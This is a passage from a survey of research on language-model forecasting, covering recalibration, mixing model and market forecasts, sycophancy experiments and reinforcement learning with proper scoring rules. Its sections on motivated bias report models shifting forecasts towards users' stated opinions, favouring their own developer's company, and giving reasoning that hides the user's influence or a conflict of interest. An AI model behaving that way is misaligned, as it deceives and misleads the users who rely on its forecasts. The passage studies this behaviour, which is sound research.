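A forecast of 0.6 corresponds to odds of 1.5 to 1. Raising 1.5 to the power 1.73 gives odds of 2.02 to 1, or a probability of 0.67. If the true probability is 0.85, the correction reduces the avoidable error from (0.6 − 0.85)² = 0.063 to 0.033. If the true probability is 0.6, the correction adds about 0.005 of error. The correction helps whenever the true probability is closer to the new forecast than to the old one, which here means above about 0.63.

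One way to extremise a group's forecasts is to average the logarithms of their odds and multiply the result by a constant. This is Platt scaling applied to an average, because raising odds to the power *a* multiplies their logarithm by *a*. Alur and colleagues prove the equivalence.

The full version of Platt scaling also adds a constant to the logarithm of the odds, which shifts every forecast in the same direction and can correct a tendency to forecast too high or too low. The AIA Forecaster leaves this constant out, so a forecast of 0.5 stays at 0.5 even if the events given that forecast happen 35% of the time.

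Recalibration lowered the AIA Forecaster's score from 0.1125 to 0.1076, a larger improvement than it got from averaging ten runs. Most of the improvement came from forecasts between 0.2 and 0.4 and between 0.6 and 0.8. Recalibration hardly changes forecasts near 0.5, and those near 0 or 1 have little room to improve.

Alur and colleagues blame hedging by the models and quote two examples. In the first, the model estimated a chance of over 99% that a swimming record would survive any given week, then lowered its forecast from 0.98 to 0.97 "to hedge" against unknown risks. In the second, the model was asked whether a bond index would rise over a month. It found that the index had risen in about 61% of past months and answered 0.60. This example is less convincing because 0.60 may still have been the right forecast, even though the index did rise.

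Averaging may have caused some of the hedging, since errors near 0 or 1 can only pull an average towards the middle. The same kind of correction also improved the median superforecaster's forecasts, with a best exponent of 1.72, so language models are not the only forecasters that need recalibration.

An exponent that suits one system can make another less accurate. The best value for the AIA Forecaster on these questions would have been 2.27. Yuan and colleagues, including a lead author of the AIA report, applied an exponent of √3 to single forecasts by GPT-5.1, and the Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Murphy found that Platt scaling brought no clear overall gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro but small gains for Kimi K2.5.

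DeepSeek needed the opposite correction on the cancer trials. It answered exactly 0 or 100% for 85% of them, which is why Platt scaling improved its Brier score so much, from 0.223 to 0.148. Its AUC barely changed (0.767 before and 0.755 after) because recalibration changes the probabilities but not how they rank the trials. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* fitted the correction on half of the trials and tested it on the other half, so the gain does not come from fitting and scoring the same outcomes. Claude, which was much less extreme, improved only from 0.101 to 0.091.

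These results favour fitting the correction to each model, but that requires suitable past questions. On the AIA Forecaster's questions, Platt scaling fitted to an older set of questions scored 0.1104, worse than the fixed √3 at 0.1076.

A learned calibrator can be more flexible than a fixed formula. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* trained a small language model to correct another model's forecast after reading both the forecast and the question, so it can adjust a forecast of 0.7 differently for different questions. The calibrator ranked questions much worse when the researchers withheld the original forecast, so most of its skill came from refining that forecast. But because it also reads the question, some of any improvement could come from information it added.

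### Adding to a market forecast

A language model's forecasts can be less accurate than a market's and still contain information that the market's forecasts lack. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that the average forecast of several models had about twice the Brier score of a prediction market, even after allowing for the market's access to more recent news. That comparison shows which forecast is better to use alone, but not whether combining them would help.

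Suppose traders in a market know the result of the first of two coin tosses and are forecasting whether both will land heads. The market's forecast is 0 if the first toss lands tails and 0.5 if it lands heads, which gives an average score of 0.125. We then mix this forecast with that of one of two models, using the best possible weight.

| Model | Model's own Brier score | Best mix with the market |
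|---|---|---|
| Knows the first toss, thinks heads has probability 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.125 |
| Knows the second toss, thinks heads has probability 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.084 |

Adding the less accurate model reduces the error by a third because it contains information about the other toss, while adding the more accurate model doesn't help because the market already reflects all its information. Similarly, the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) says that a weaker forecaster with uncorrelated errors can contribute more to an ensemble than a stronger but redundant one.

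Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, give the general formula. Let *e* be the market's forecast minus the outcome, and *d* the model's forecast minus the market's. Moving the market's forecast a fraction λ of the way towards the model's gives an average squared error of

E[*e*²] + 2λE[*de*] + λ²E[*d*²]

where E means the average over many questions. The best fraction is −E[*de*]/E[*d*²], and it lowers the Brier score by E[*de*]²/E[*d*²]. The size of the disagreement is therefore not enough. It has to go with the market's errors, for example by being negative when the market is too high. For the second model in the table, E[*de*] is −0.1 and E[*d*²] is 0.245, so the best fraction is 0.41 and the gain is 0.041.

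Tiwari and colleagues tested this on 4,974 resolved questions, using four open-weight models without search. The existing forecasts came from markets, human forecasting crowds and, for some data series, statistical models. After recalibration, these forecasts scored 0.0757, while the best language model scored 0.0946, or 25% worse. Combining all the forecasts, using weights learned only from questions that had already resolved, gave a score of 0.0732, an improvement of 3.35%.

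Because the combination was compared with recalibrated forecasts, its gain is less likely to be a simple correction for hedging. But about 0.0011 of the 0.0025 improvement came from fitting separate weights for each source of questions, and some of that could come from correcting each source's own bias. The models' training text may also have contained some of the outcomes, although their training cutoffs were at least 31 days before the forecast dates. On a later set of 1,173 questions, the gain was similar, at 0.0023, but the confidence interval included zero.

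The gain was smaller where more people had taken part. In the quarter of market and crowd questions with the least participation, the language models received a combined weight of 0.20, compared with 0.03 in the quarter with the most. On Polymarket, the improvement was only 0.0004 and could have been due to chance. This is consistent with prices in busy markets already reflecting most of the information a model could add, though busy and quiet markets may also differ in other ways.

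Alur and colleagues found a larger benefit from a system that searches, the AIA Forecaster. On their 1,610 market questions, it scored 0.126 and the market scored 0.111, but a mixture of the two with a third of the weight on the AIA Forecaster scored 0.106. The questions came from only 322 markets, each with forecasts on five dates, so they provide less evidence than 1,610 independent questions would.

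On the easier ForecastBench market questions, the same method gave the AIA Forecaster 87% of the weight, and the mixture did no better than the AIA Forecaster alone. Alur and colleagues conclude that the market price added no information. But the forecasts they mixed scored 0.075, which matches the score of the version that already had the price in its prompt. If they used that version, its forecasts already took the price into account before the mixing.

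To measure what a model adds, it is better to ask for its forecast before showing it anyone else's. When Tiwari and colleagues showed their models the existing forecast first, the benefit of combining the two fell by about half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072.

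## Changing what the user appears to believe or want

Besides the question and the evidence, a prompt can show what the user believes or hopes. For example, someone might mention owning shares in a company before asking whether its profits will rise. If the model then gives a higher probability than it would have given from the same evidence without that remark, its forecast shows motivated bias.

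Motivated bias is a lean towards a conclusion that someone wants, or that training has rewarded, rather than one the evidence supports. Sycophancy is one form of it. The definition describes behaviour and does not assume that a model has desires. To test for motivated bias, a researcher keeps the evidence fixed, changes what the user or developer would like to hear, and checks whether the forecast shifts.

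Keeping the evidence fixed is difficult because a user's opinion can be evidence. Suppose users are right 60% of the time when they predict an event, and also when they predict that it won't happen. Learning that a user expects the event should then multiply the odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, which moves a forecast from 0.5 to 0.6. Only the part of a shift beyond 0.6 would be sycophancy. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) similarly notes that a model that adopts a user's correct belief about a fact may be updating properly.

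### A stranger's opinion as a control

*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025, later revised) estimates that excess by comparing how a model responds to the user's opinion with how it responds to someone else's. The model gets the same question in three versions. The first contains no opinion, the second says that a person with a common first name believes the outcome will occur, and the third says "I believe" instead.

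One of the three tasks is a kind of forecasting, in which the model reads part of a negotiation or an attempt at persuasion and gives the probability of a certain outcome. The other two tasks ask whether an action is moral and whether a particular culture would accept it. Each question also includes a piece of evidence. For the conversations, GPT-5.1 wrote a hypothetical development that should make the outcome more likely. Two annotators judged 77% of the developments they checked to be of high quality.

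Atwell and colleagues measure shifts in log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The table gives the average shift towards the stated opinion. The last two rows show versions of the smallest model that the researchers trained to be more consistent.

| Model | Stranger's opinion instead of none | User's opinion instead of stranger's | User's opinion instead of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.083 | 0.069 | 0.152 |
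| GPT-4o mini | 0.323 | 0.075 | 0.398 |
| Phi-4 | 0.183 | 0.201 | 0.294 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.264 | 0.351 | 0.641 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.079 | 0.624 | 0.551 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.042 | 1.163 | 1.161 |
| Llama 3.2 1B after BayesSFT | 0.657 | 0.120 | 0.776 |
| Llama 3.2 1B after BayesDPO | 0.294 | 0.408 | 0.696 |

GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 shifted their forecasts by almost the same extra amount when an opinion came from the user instead of a stranger, enough to move a forecast from 0.5 to about 0.52. Without the stranger for comparison, GPT-4o mini would have looked far more sycophantic, at 0.398 compared with 0.152 for Claude Haiku 4.5. But it moved nearly as much for a stranger as for the user. Llama 3.2 3B barely reacted to a stranger, while the user's opinion moved its forecast from 0.5 to about 0.65. That would be reasonable only if knowing that the opinion was the user's nearly doubled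 the odds.

The stranger is an imperfect control. Atwell and colleagues acknowledge that a user who quotes only one outside opinion may seem to share it, so the first column could include some sycophancy. A user may also know more about the question than a stranger known only by first name, which would justify part of the shift in the second column. The published shifts combine all three tasks, so the size of the effect on forecasting alone is unclear. All six models are small or old, so the results may not hold for current systems.

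### Right for the wrong reason

The same study asks whether opinions pull a model away from what its own stated probabilities imply. Suppose a model gives an outcome a probability of 0.4 before seeing a piece of evidence. It also says that the evidence would turn up with probability 0.6 if the outcome were going to happen and 0.3 if it were not. By Bayes' rule, its probability after seeing the evidence should be

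0.6 × 0.4 / (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.57

If the model gives 0.50, it has underreacted to the evidence, and a sycophantic shift to 0.57 would remove the error by accident. If the model gives 0.65, it has overreacted, and a shift of the same size, to 0.72, would almost double the error.

When GPT-4o mini moved towards the user's opinion, its root mean squared error fell by 0.104 where it had underreacted and rose by 0.097 where it had overreacted. Over all questions, the error hardly changed. It had to rise in the overreaction cases, because Atwell and colleagues selected those in which the forecast was already above the Bayesian value and the user's opinion raised it further. In the underreaction cases, a large shift could have overshot the Bayesian value and increased the error, but the error fell for all six models.

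This measure uses the same Bayesian value for all three versions of the question, so it gives the user's opinion no weight. A model that started at exactly 0.57 and moved slightly in response to a well-informed user's opinion would appear to have become less rational. The comparison with a stranger avoids this problem.

### Recalibration and training on consistent answers

Atwell and colleagues first tried recalibration, fitting a rising curve to past outcomes to correct the model's initial probabilities. They then multiplied the odds of each later forecast by the same factor by which the correction had changed the initial odds. For example, correcting an initial forecast from 0.5 to 0.4 multiplies its odds by two thirds, so the odds after the evidence are also multiplied by two thirds. Correcting both forecasts reduced the average distance from the Bayesian value, whereas correcting only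 the initial probabilities increased it.

However, this kind of recalibration cannot reduce the sycophantic shift. Multiplying the odds by a factor adds the same constant to the log odds with and without the user's opinion, so the difference between them stays the same. Consistent with this, the user-specific shift was 0.069 before and after recalibration for Claude Haiku 4.5, and went from 0.624 to 0.613 for Llama 3.2 3B.

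The other two remedies change the model, and the researchers tested them only on Llama 3.2 1B. For BayesSFT, they collected the 600 answers that were closest to the Bayesian value when the prompt contained no opinion, and trained the model to give those answers in all three versions of the question. For BayesDPO, they showed the model pairs of candidate answers and trained it to prefer the more Bayesian one. Both methods brought the model's answers closer to the Bayesian value.

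BayesSFT also cut the user-specific shift from 1.163 to 0.120, but this overstates the improvement. The shift for a stranger's opinion rose from about zero to 0.657, so the trained model still moved a long way when anyone expressed a view. When the researchers averaged five sampled answers instead of taking one, BayesSFT increased the total shift from 0.505 to 0.774. BayesDPO lowered the total shift in both cases, to 0.696 with one answer and 0.344 with the average, so it is the more convincing of the two.

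### How sycophancy appears in a BIN analysis

None of these papers applies the BIN model to sycophancy, but we can use the model's equations to calculate sycophancy's effect. Suppose the base rate is 0.5 and, without any user's opinion, a language model has information of 0.5, no bias and no noise. If each user's opinion then shifts the language model's interpretation up or down by 0.5, a forecast of 0.5 becomes 0.76 or 0.24.

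| Users' opinions | Brier score | Bias | Information | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | 0.167 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Always Yes | 0.210 | +0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Yes or No, unrelated to the outcome | 0.210 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Yes or No, right 70% of the time | 0.148 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.14 |

Sycophancy counts as bias only if users lean the same way on average. If half of them push the forecast up and half push it down, regardless of the outcome, the effect counts as noise, for the same reason that reversing the wording of half the questions turns bias into noise. The Brier score is still as bad as when every user says Yes.

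If users' opinions correlate with the outcomes, part of the shift they cause in the forecast is information, and the score can improve. In this example, moving this far improves the score only if users are right more than about 64% of the time. The calculation assumes that users' opinions are independent of the model's evidence, given the outcome. Users who had read the same news as the model would probably need to be right more often.

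An effect that is noise across all users can be a bias for one of them. Someone who is always hopeful about their own projects will get forecasts that are too high every time. Running the prompt again doesn't help, because every rollout is biased in the same direction. To detect the bias, the user has to change the prompt, for example by removing their opinion or stating the opposite one.

Most forecasting benchmarks would also miss this error, because their prompts don't include a user's opinion. A model could do well in a tournament and still give worse forecasts to users who state their opinion.

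### Believers, sceptics and investors

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cheating by AI agents, includes a small part that is the most direct test on real future events. Nine recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, answered seven questions about the probability of long-term developments, such as a crewed landing on Mars or a treatment that halts Alzheimer's disease, both by 2040. Each model answered every question 100 times in each of three versions. One version had no introduction. In the other two, the user claimed to work in the field and to expect the development sooner than most people do in one version, and later in the other.

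Phan and colleagues express each shift as a share of the room available, so a forecast that starts at 0.60 has 0.40 of room to rise and 0.60 to fall. Claude Fable, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini moved 1% to 7% of the way to 1 for a believer, but 22% to 34% of the way to 0 for a sceptic. From 0.60, that would mean a rise of at most 3 percentage points or a fall of 13 to 20. DeepSeek moved about half of the way in either direction.

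These shifts are not all sycophancy, because a neuroscientist's view of Alzheimer's research is better evidence than a random user's. The test has no version in which the user quotes another neuroscientist, which would help separate deference to expertise from a tendency to agree with the user. The difference between believers and sceptics could also be partly reasonable. People often expect specialists to be enthusiastic about their own field, so a specialist's doubts may be more informative than their optimism.

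The results on these seven questions also overstate how common the effect is, because the researchers chose questions on which models' forecasts had moved in both directions in earlier tests. None of the outcomes is known yet, so nobody can say whether the forecasts got worse.

An eighth question involved a financial stake rather than an opinion. The user was about to invest in an AI company and asked for the odds that the AI bubble would burst within five years. Phan and colleagues count a lower probability as a shift towards what the user wants. But in an earlier check, users who planned to bet against AI companies also received lower probabilities, although they would have profited from a crash. Mentioning an investment may therefore lower the forecast whichever outcome the user wants.

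### Forecasts about a model's own developer

The bubble question comes from *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether models favour the company that made them. Each prompt named one of six companies as the investment, and the study collected 1,000 answers per company for each of three wordings. A forecast about the whole industry should not depend much on which company one user is thinking of investing in.

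Claude Opus 4.7 put the chance of a crash 6.5 percentage points lower when the user named Anthropic, its developer, than when the user named another company. The differences for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 were 2.3 and 3.2 points. The forecasts from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 did not favor OpenAI overall, and Gemini 3.1 Pro put the chance about 1.2 points higher when the user named Google.

A second test makes it less likely that the models treated the question as being about the named company, whose prospects could reasonably matter. The user quoted a post by Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, and asked how likely it was that any company would reach artificial general intelligence by 2035 using such models. The post ended by tagging one company, which should not have affected the answer. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a probability 3.2 points higher when the post tagged Anthropic, while Gemini gave one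 3.9 points lower when it tagged Google.

The results for some models depend on the wording. Claude Opus 4.6 showed almost no preference in one version of the bubble question and a gap of 3.7 points in another. The small differences for the GPT models changed direction between wordings. Averaging across wordings is therefore essential here.

The experiment shows that the forecasts change with the company's name. Betley and colleagues attribute this to the models' values, but the experiment doesn't establish that cause. A useful further check would be to tell a model that a different company made it. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) did this with word associations, and the models then preferred the company that matched their assigned identity. Nobody appears to have repeated that test with forecasts.

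The size of the error is also unknown, because nobody knows the correct probability of a crash. If the forecast for other companies were exactly right, a bias of 6.5 points would add only 0.065² = 0.004 to the expected Brier score. Claude often mentioned a conflict of interest in its reasoning about the bubble, but it rarely acknowledged that the conflict had affected its forecast. In the test with the tagged post, the models' reasoning mostly contained no mention of a conflict.

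### Wishful and partisan forecasts

A user's stated opinion usually provides some evidence about the answer, but a hope alone provides very little, so hopes should give a cleaner test of motivated bias. Betley and colleagues ran a close version of this test using estimates of existing quantities, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. In one version, the user and a friend had bet on whether the model's estimate would exceed a threshold, and the winner would choose a charity. The bet provided no evidence about the number of spots, but the Claude models' estimates tended to fall on the side that let the user choose. Gemini showed a much weaker effect and GPT-5.5 showed none.

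*OptimismBench* measures agreement with the question more than wishful thinking in general. It asks separately for the probabilities of success and failure in written scenarios and counts a total above 100% as optimism. Like other checks on pairs of opposites, this detects a model that agrees with whatever the question proposes. It can miss a model that consistently favours success, because that model's two probabilities can still add up to 100%.

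GPT-5.4 mini seems to agree with the question in this way, since its answers average about 57% when asked about success and 56% when asked about failure. The finding that 14 of 16 models are "optimistic" is therefore better evidence of agreement with the question than of optimism. This agreement resembles the lean towards Yes on tournament questions.

The benchmark shows that this tendency depends on post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training lowered the score in all five pairs of Qwen models and raised it in all four pairs of Llama models. Warning GPT-5.4 about optimism lowered its average estimate by 3.6 percentage points but did not remove the tendency.

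Evidence of political slant in forecasts is older and weaker. *LLM Generated Distribution-Based Prediction of US Electoral Results, Part I* (2024) found that models generally favoured Democratic candidates in swing states but not in states where one party was sure to win. The exception was the 2016 election, whose result was in the training data. This pattern could come from a political preference or from training text full of polls and articles that overestimated Democratic support. An election also provides little independent evidence, because one national polling error can affect every swing state.

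*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) varies the user's political identity, the user's stated opinion and a persona assigned to the model, which could help separate the causes. But it measures the models' political positions, not their forecasts.

No published experiment appears to vary a user's hopes, party or assigned persona and then score the forecasts against outcomes. A researcher could easily run one by asking a model about the same congressional races on behalf of a Democrat, a Republican and a user who mentions no party. Luck in the outcomes would cancel in the differences between the average errors, and the Brier scores would show whether any shifts in the forecasts made them less accurate.

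### The wording of the comparison

Any such test needs a neutral prompt for comparison, and the wording of that prompt can determine the result. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested this on personal choices, such as what to name a cat. A user might ask whether Luna is the better name, or say that it is and add either "right?" or "maybe?". The July version of the paper covered 45 models, and an October revision extended this to 106.

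Adding "right?" lowered agreement by 7 percentage points on average compared with one neutral question. The reduction was 1 point compared with a neutral question that named both options, and 17 points compared with "Should I go with Luna?" The models were nearly the same each time, but how often they agreed with the neutral question changed most.

Comparing the two tags with each other avoids this problem. The tentative "maybe?" produced about 27 points more agreement than "right?" with the first wording, and 103 of the 106 models agreed more with "maybe?". Part of the gap may arise because "maybe" makes a weaker claim, which is easier to accept. Still, many newer models that resisted "right?" agreed more when the user said plainly that they had chosen an option, so a model that resists one phrase may still be sycophantic. Parikh measured only yes-or-no agreement with personal choices. The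 equivalent precaution for forecasts is to compare two prompts that differ only in the direction of the user's opinion.

### Reasoning and instructions

Letting a model reason before it answers usually reduces sycophancy. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave six older models questions with a suggested answer, either from the user or from "a Stanford professor". When Qwen 2.5 7B had originally answered a factual question correctly, it switched to the user's wrong suggestion 38% of the time without reasoning and 8% with it. But for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reasoning raised the rate from 8% to 17%.

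The professor's suggestions usually had more influence than the user's. Giving more weight to a professor is reasonable in general, but every suggestion on the factual questions was wrong.

Reasoning can also hide the influence of the user's suggestion. When reasoning led the open-weight models towards the suggested answer, it often contained faulty logic, calculation errors or invented facts that supported that answer. On questions of opinion, it tended to give only one side. It was otherwise similar to unbiased reasoning in length, vocabulary and tone. Feng and colleagues did not test forecasts, where the problem could be harder to spot because a one-sided selection of true facts can justify almost any probability between 0.3 and 0.7.

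A one-sided selection of evidence can mislead even a user who reasons correctly. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) prove that if someone treats examples chosen to fit their own theory as a fair sample, they become more confident but, on average, get no closer to the truth. The researchers then asked 557 people to work out a hidden rule about sets of three numbers with a chatbot's help. When the chatbot gave random examples that satisfied the rule, 29.5% of participants discovered it, compared with 5.9% when the chatbot used GPT-5.1's default behaviour. A chatbot could similarly mislead a user who asks for news about a merger they expect to succeed, even if it never states a probability.

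Telling a model not to be sycophantic does not reliably work. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) tested this instruction on contested yes-or-no questions, each followed by a hint that the answer was Yes or that it was No. The instruction partly reduced sycophancy in some models and increased it in others.

A more structured prompt worked better. It gave ten worked examples in which the model identifies the user's assumption, considers what it would answer under the opposite assumption, and then answers from general knowledge. The prompt reduced the effect of the hints to nearly zero in most models. Claude Haiku 4.5, which already tended to contradict emphatic hints, overcorrected. With the new prompt, it answered Yes less than half as often after an emphatic hint towards Yes as after one towards No.

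Removing the effect of a user's opinion from a forecast entirely would throw away whatever the user knows. It may be better to ask for the model's forecast without mentioning the opinion, then combine that forecast with the opinion, using a weight based on the user's past accuracy. The formula for the best weight when mixing a model with a prediction market would also apply here. A user with no record of past forecasts would have to guess the weight, but could still see how far the opinion had moved the answer.

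## Training models on resolved events

Most of the remedies so far change a model's prompt, its evidence or how its answers are processed. A developer can instead train the model itself on events that have already resolved, so that each forecast is better from the start. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the attempts that earned a higher reward more likely. For a forecaster, the reward is usually a proper score.

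### From outcomes to rewards

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used this method to train Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, on 5,120 yes-or-no questions. For each question, they froze a collection of news articles at a certain date and asked about an event that would resolve after that date. A second language model then read later news to determine the outcome. This second model never saw the forecasts, so the forecaster could not influence its own grades.

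During training, Qwen3-32B produced four rollouts from the question and the earlier articles. Each rollout received a log score, which is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, and its reasoning was not graded. The training algorithm, a version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), subtracted the average of the four scores from each. It then made rollouts with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.

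Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.3 and the four rollouts forecast 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The table shows each rollout's reward minus the group average, with rewards based on the Brier score to keep the numbers simple.

| Forecast | If the event happens | If it does not | Average over many such events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.34 | +0.26 | +0.08 |
| 0.4 | −0.06 | +0.14 | +0.08 |
| 0.6 | +0.14 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
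| 0.8 | +0.26 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

If the event happens, training reinforces the forecast of 0.8 the most, although it is the worst of the four. Over many such events, the luck in the outcomes averages out, and training reinforces only 0.2 and 0.4 on balance. Extra rollouts on the same question don't average out the luck because they are all scored against the same outcome, so this kind of training needs thousands of questions.

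Turtel and colleagues tested the model on 293 Metaculus questions and on 500 questions generated the same way as the training questions. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies across ten groups of forecasts, sorted by probability.

| Model | Brier score, Metaculus | ECE, Metaculus | Brier score, generated | ECE, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
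| Qwen3-32B, one run | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3-32B, median of seven runs | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-235B, one run | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |
| Trained Qwen3-32B, one run | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |

The untrained model did barely better than always answering 0.5, which scores 0.25. Taking the median of seven runs helped slightly on one set and hurt slightly on the other, so variation between runs explains little of the gain from training.

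Poor calibration explains much more. If the forecasts in a group are 0.2 too high on average, subtracting 0.2 from each lowers the group's Brier score by 0.04, the square of 0.2. Correcting all ten groups this way lowers the total score by at least the square of the ECE. For the untrained model on Metaculus, that square is 0.047. Training improved the score by 0.068, so recalibration alone might have achieved about 70% of the gain. This estimate is somewhat generous because the correction is fitted to the test questions themselves. Turtel and colleagues did not compare their model with a recalibrated version of the untrained model, so their results do not show how much the model learned beyond better calibration.

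Some leakage is also possible. Turtel and colleagues tested forecasts made from February 2025 onwards and state that the training events resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff. But Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* that Qwen3 has no official cutoff date and that its weights were released in April 2025. They therefore began their own test in May. Leakage would also help the untrained model, but it could help the trained model more if training had taught it to make better use of what it remembered.

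An earlier experiment, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), improved a 14-billion-parameter model's Brier score on Polymarket questions from 0.215 to 0.190, while the market scored 0.151. The 0.190 came from averaging seven runs of the trained model, so the improvement reflects both training and averaging.

### How a proper score can still train overconfidence

After subtracting the average reward, standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a step that all the versions above left out or modified. The division is harmless when an answer is simply right or wrong, but it distorts probabilities. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.8 and three rollouts forecast 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The table shows the average reinforcement each receives over many such events, again with the Brier score as the reward.

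| Forecast | Average subtracted | Average subtracted, then divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.003 | −0.81 |
| 0.8 | +0.007 | +0.17 |
| 0.9 | −0.003 | +0.64 |

The division changes the forecast that training favours from the correct one to 0.9. The three rewards lie about four times as far apart when the event does not happen as when it does, because confident mistakes are penalised heavily. The division removes that difference in scale, which also removes most of the extra penalty for overconfidence.

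Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, showed the effect on 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories with known odds. A simple model trained with the division learned to answer 0.99 for every category with a probability above 0.5 and 0.01 for every category below it. Its ECE was 0.24, compared with 0.002 without the division. The same happened when they trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of gene experiments, where the error was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it.

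Recalibration could change such a model's forecast of 0.99 to a more sensible number, but it could not restore the distinction between events with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9. On the artificial questions, the AUC, which measures how well the forecasts rank events, was 0.75 with the division and 0.82 without it.

Ye and colleagues found similar damage when they trained AlphaBet, their search agent, on news questions with several possible answers. Their Brier score sums the squared errors over all the options, so it ranges from 0 to 2. When the log score was the reward, the trained model's Brier score was 0.779 with the division and 0.687 without it, although it picked the right answer about equally often in both cases. Most of the difference was in the reliability term of Murphy's split. They also prove that with more than two options the distortion can flatten the probabilities or shift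 them between options, depending on the spread of rewards for each outcome.

### Five proper scoring rules compared

Even without that distortion, the choice of scoring rule may affect what a model learns. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, separately with each of five rewards. The 7,076 training questions and 965 test questions all came from news events between July 2024 and January 2026. The prompt contained summaries of earlier articles, and the model could not search, so any gain in information had to come from better use of facts already in the prompt.

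All five rewards are proper, so with unlimited training the best strategy under each is to report the true probability. But they penalise the same error differently in different parts of the probability scale. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who says 0.10 when the true probability is 0.05 loses as much in expectation as one who says 0.55 when it is 0.50. Under the log score, the first loses 3.3 times as much as the second. This ratio is about 0.5 for the spherical score, 17 for Beta(2,8), which emphasises low probabilities, and 0.0003 for Beta(8,8), which emphasises probabilities near 0.5.

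In a short training run, the model learns most where its rollouts receive clearly different rewards. Under Beta(8,8), forecasts of 0.05 and 0.10 receive almost the same reward, so the model barely learns to distinguish them. This matters because only 28.5% of the test questions resolved Yes, so many warranted low probabilities.

The last three columns of the table use the BIN model to divide the improvement over the untrained model into three components. Each figure is a percentage of the untrained model's estimated Brier score, and a negative figure means the component got worse.

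| Reward | Brier score | ECE | AUC | Less bias | Less noise | More information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 | | | |
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 6.06% | 2.60% | 1.29% |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 5.75% | 0.44% | 3.70% |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 6.35% | −0.38% | 2.16% |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 6.63% | 0.36% | 1.90% |
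| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 3.73% | −1.57% | 3.68% |

Always answering 0.285 would have scored 0.204, so the untrained model already had some skill. Beta(8,8) left calibration almost as poor as before, which is consistent with how weakly it penalizes errors at low probabilities.

Lower bias accounts for more than half of the estimated improvement under every reward. In the human tournaments, noise was the largest component. The untrained model probably overestimated the chance of Yes, since training moved many forecasts towards zero. Some of that apparent bias may have been hedging.

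The models may also have learned how often this kind of question resolves Yes. The training and test questions came from the same procedure, and their base rates were almost equal, at 27.0% and 28.5%. Part of the benefit could disappear on questions with a different base rate. Recalibrating the untrained model might again have achieved much of the benefit, since the square of that model's ECE is 0.012, over half of the 0.021 improvement from the Brier reward.

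### Training compared with five untrained runs

Taking the median of five runs of the untrained model lowered the score to 0.1788, about a third of the improvement from training with the Brier reward. Averaging an unlimited number of untrained runs would, by calculation, lower it only to about 0.177, while one run of the trained model scored 0.1648. Training therefore did more than remove variation between runs.

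Training removed some of the variation between runs. Taking the median of five runs improved the Brier score of the untrained model by 0.0073, the Brier-trained model by 0.0038 and the log-trained model by 0.0026. If the median reduces variation as much as an average would, these gains imply standard deviations between runs of about 10, 7 and 6 percentage points.

For the Brier-trained model, this reduction should have improved the score by about 2% of its original value, but lower noise accounts for an improvement of only 0.44% in the BIN model. BIN noise also includes mistakes shared by all runs and a tendency to make forecasts that are too extreme. If the estimates are right, at least one of these must have increased.

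### More information or bolder forecasts

The small differences in total score between the rules are not reliable. When the log and Brier conditions were repeated with three random seeds each, the Brier-trained models scored between 0.1635 and 0.1682, a wider range than the gap between the best four rules in the main comparison. The log reward did slightly better on average, at 0.1651 compared with 0.1662.

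The differences in the BIN estimates were more robust. Over the three seeds, the Brier-trained models had more information than the log-trained ones, worth 2.46% of the score, but also more noise (2.28%) and more bias (1.19%). The paper gives each difference a probability above 0.999.

However, the log score could well have just trained more cautious models, because it punishes confident mistakes more severely than the Brier score does. The two groups of models ranked events equally well, with an average AUC of 0.7395 each, but the Brier-trained models were less well calibrated. Exaggerating forecasts also raises the BIN estimates of both information and noise, even if nothing else changes.

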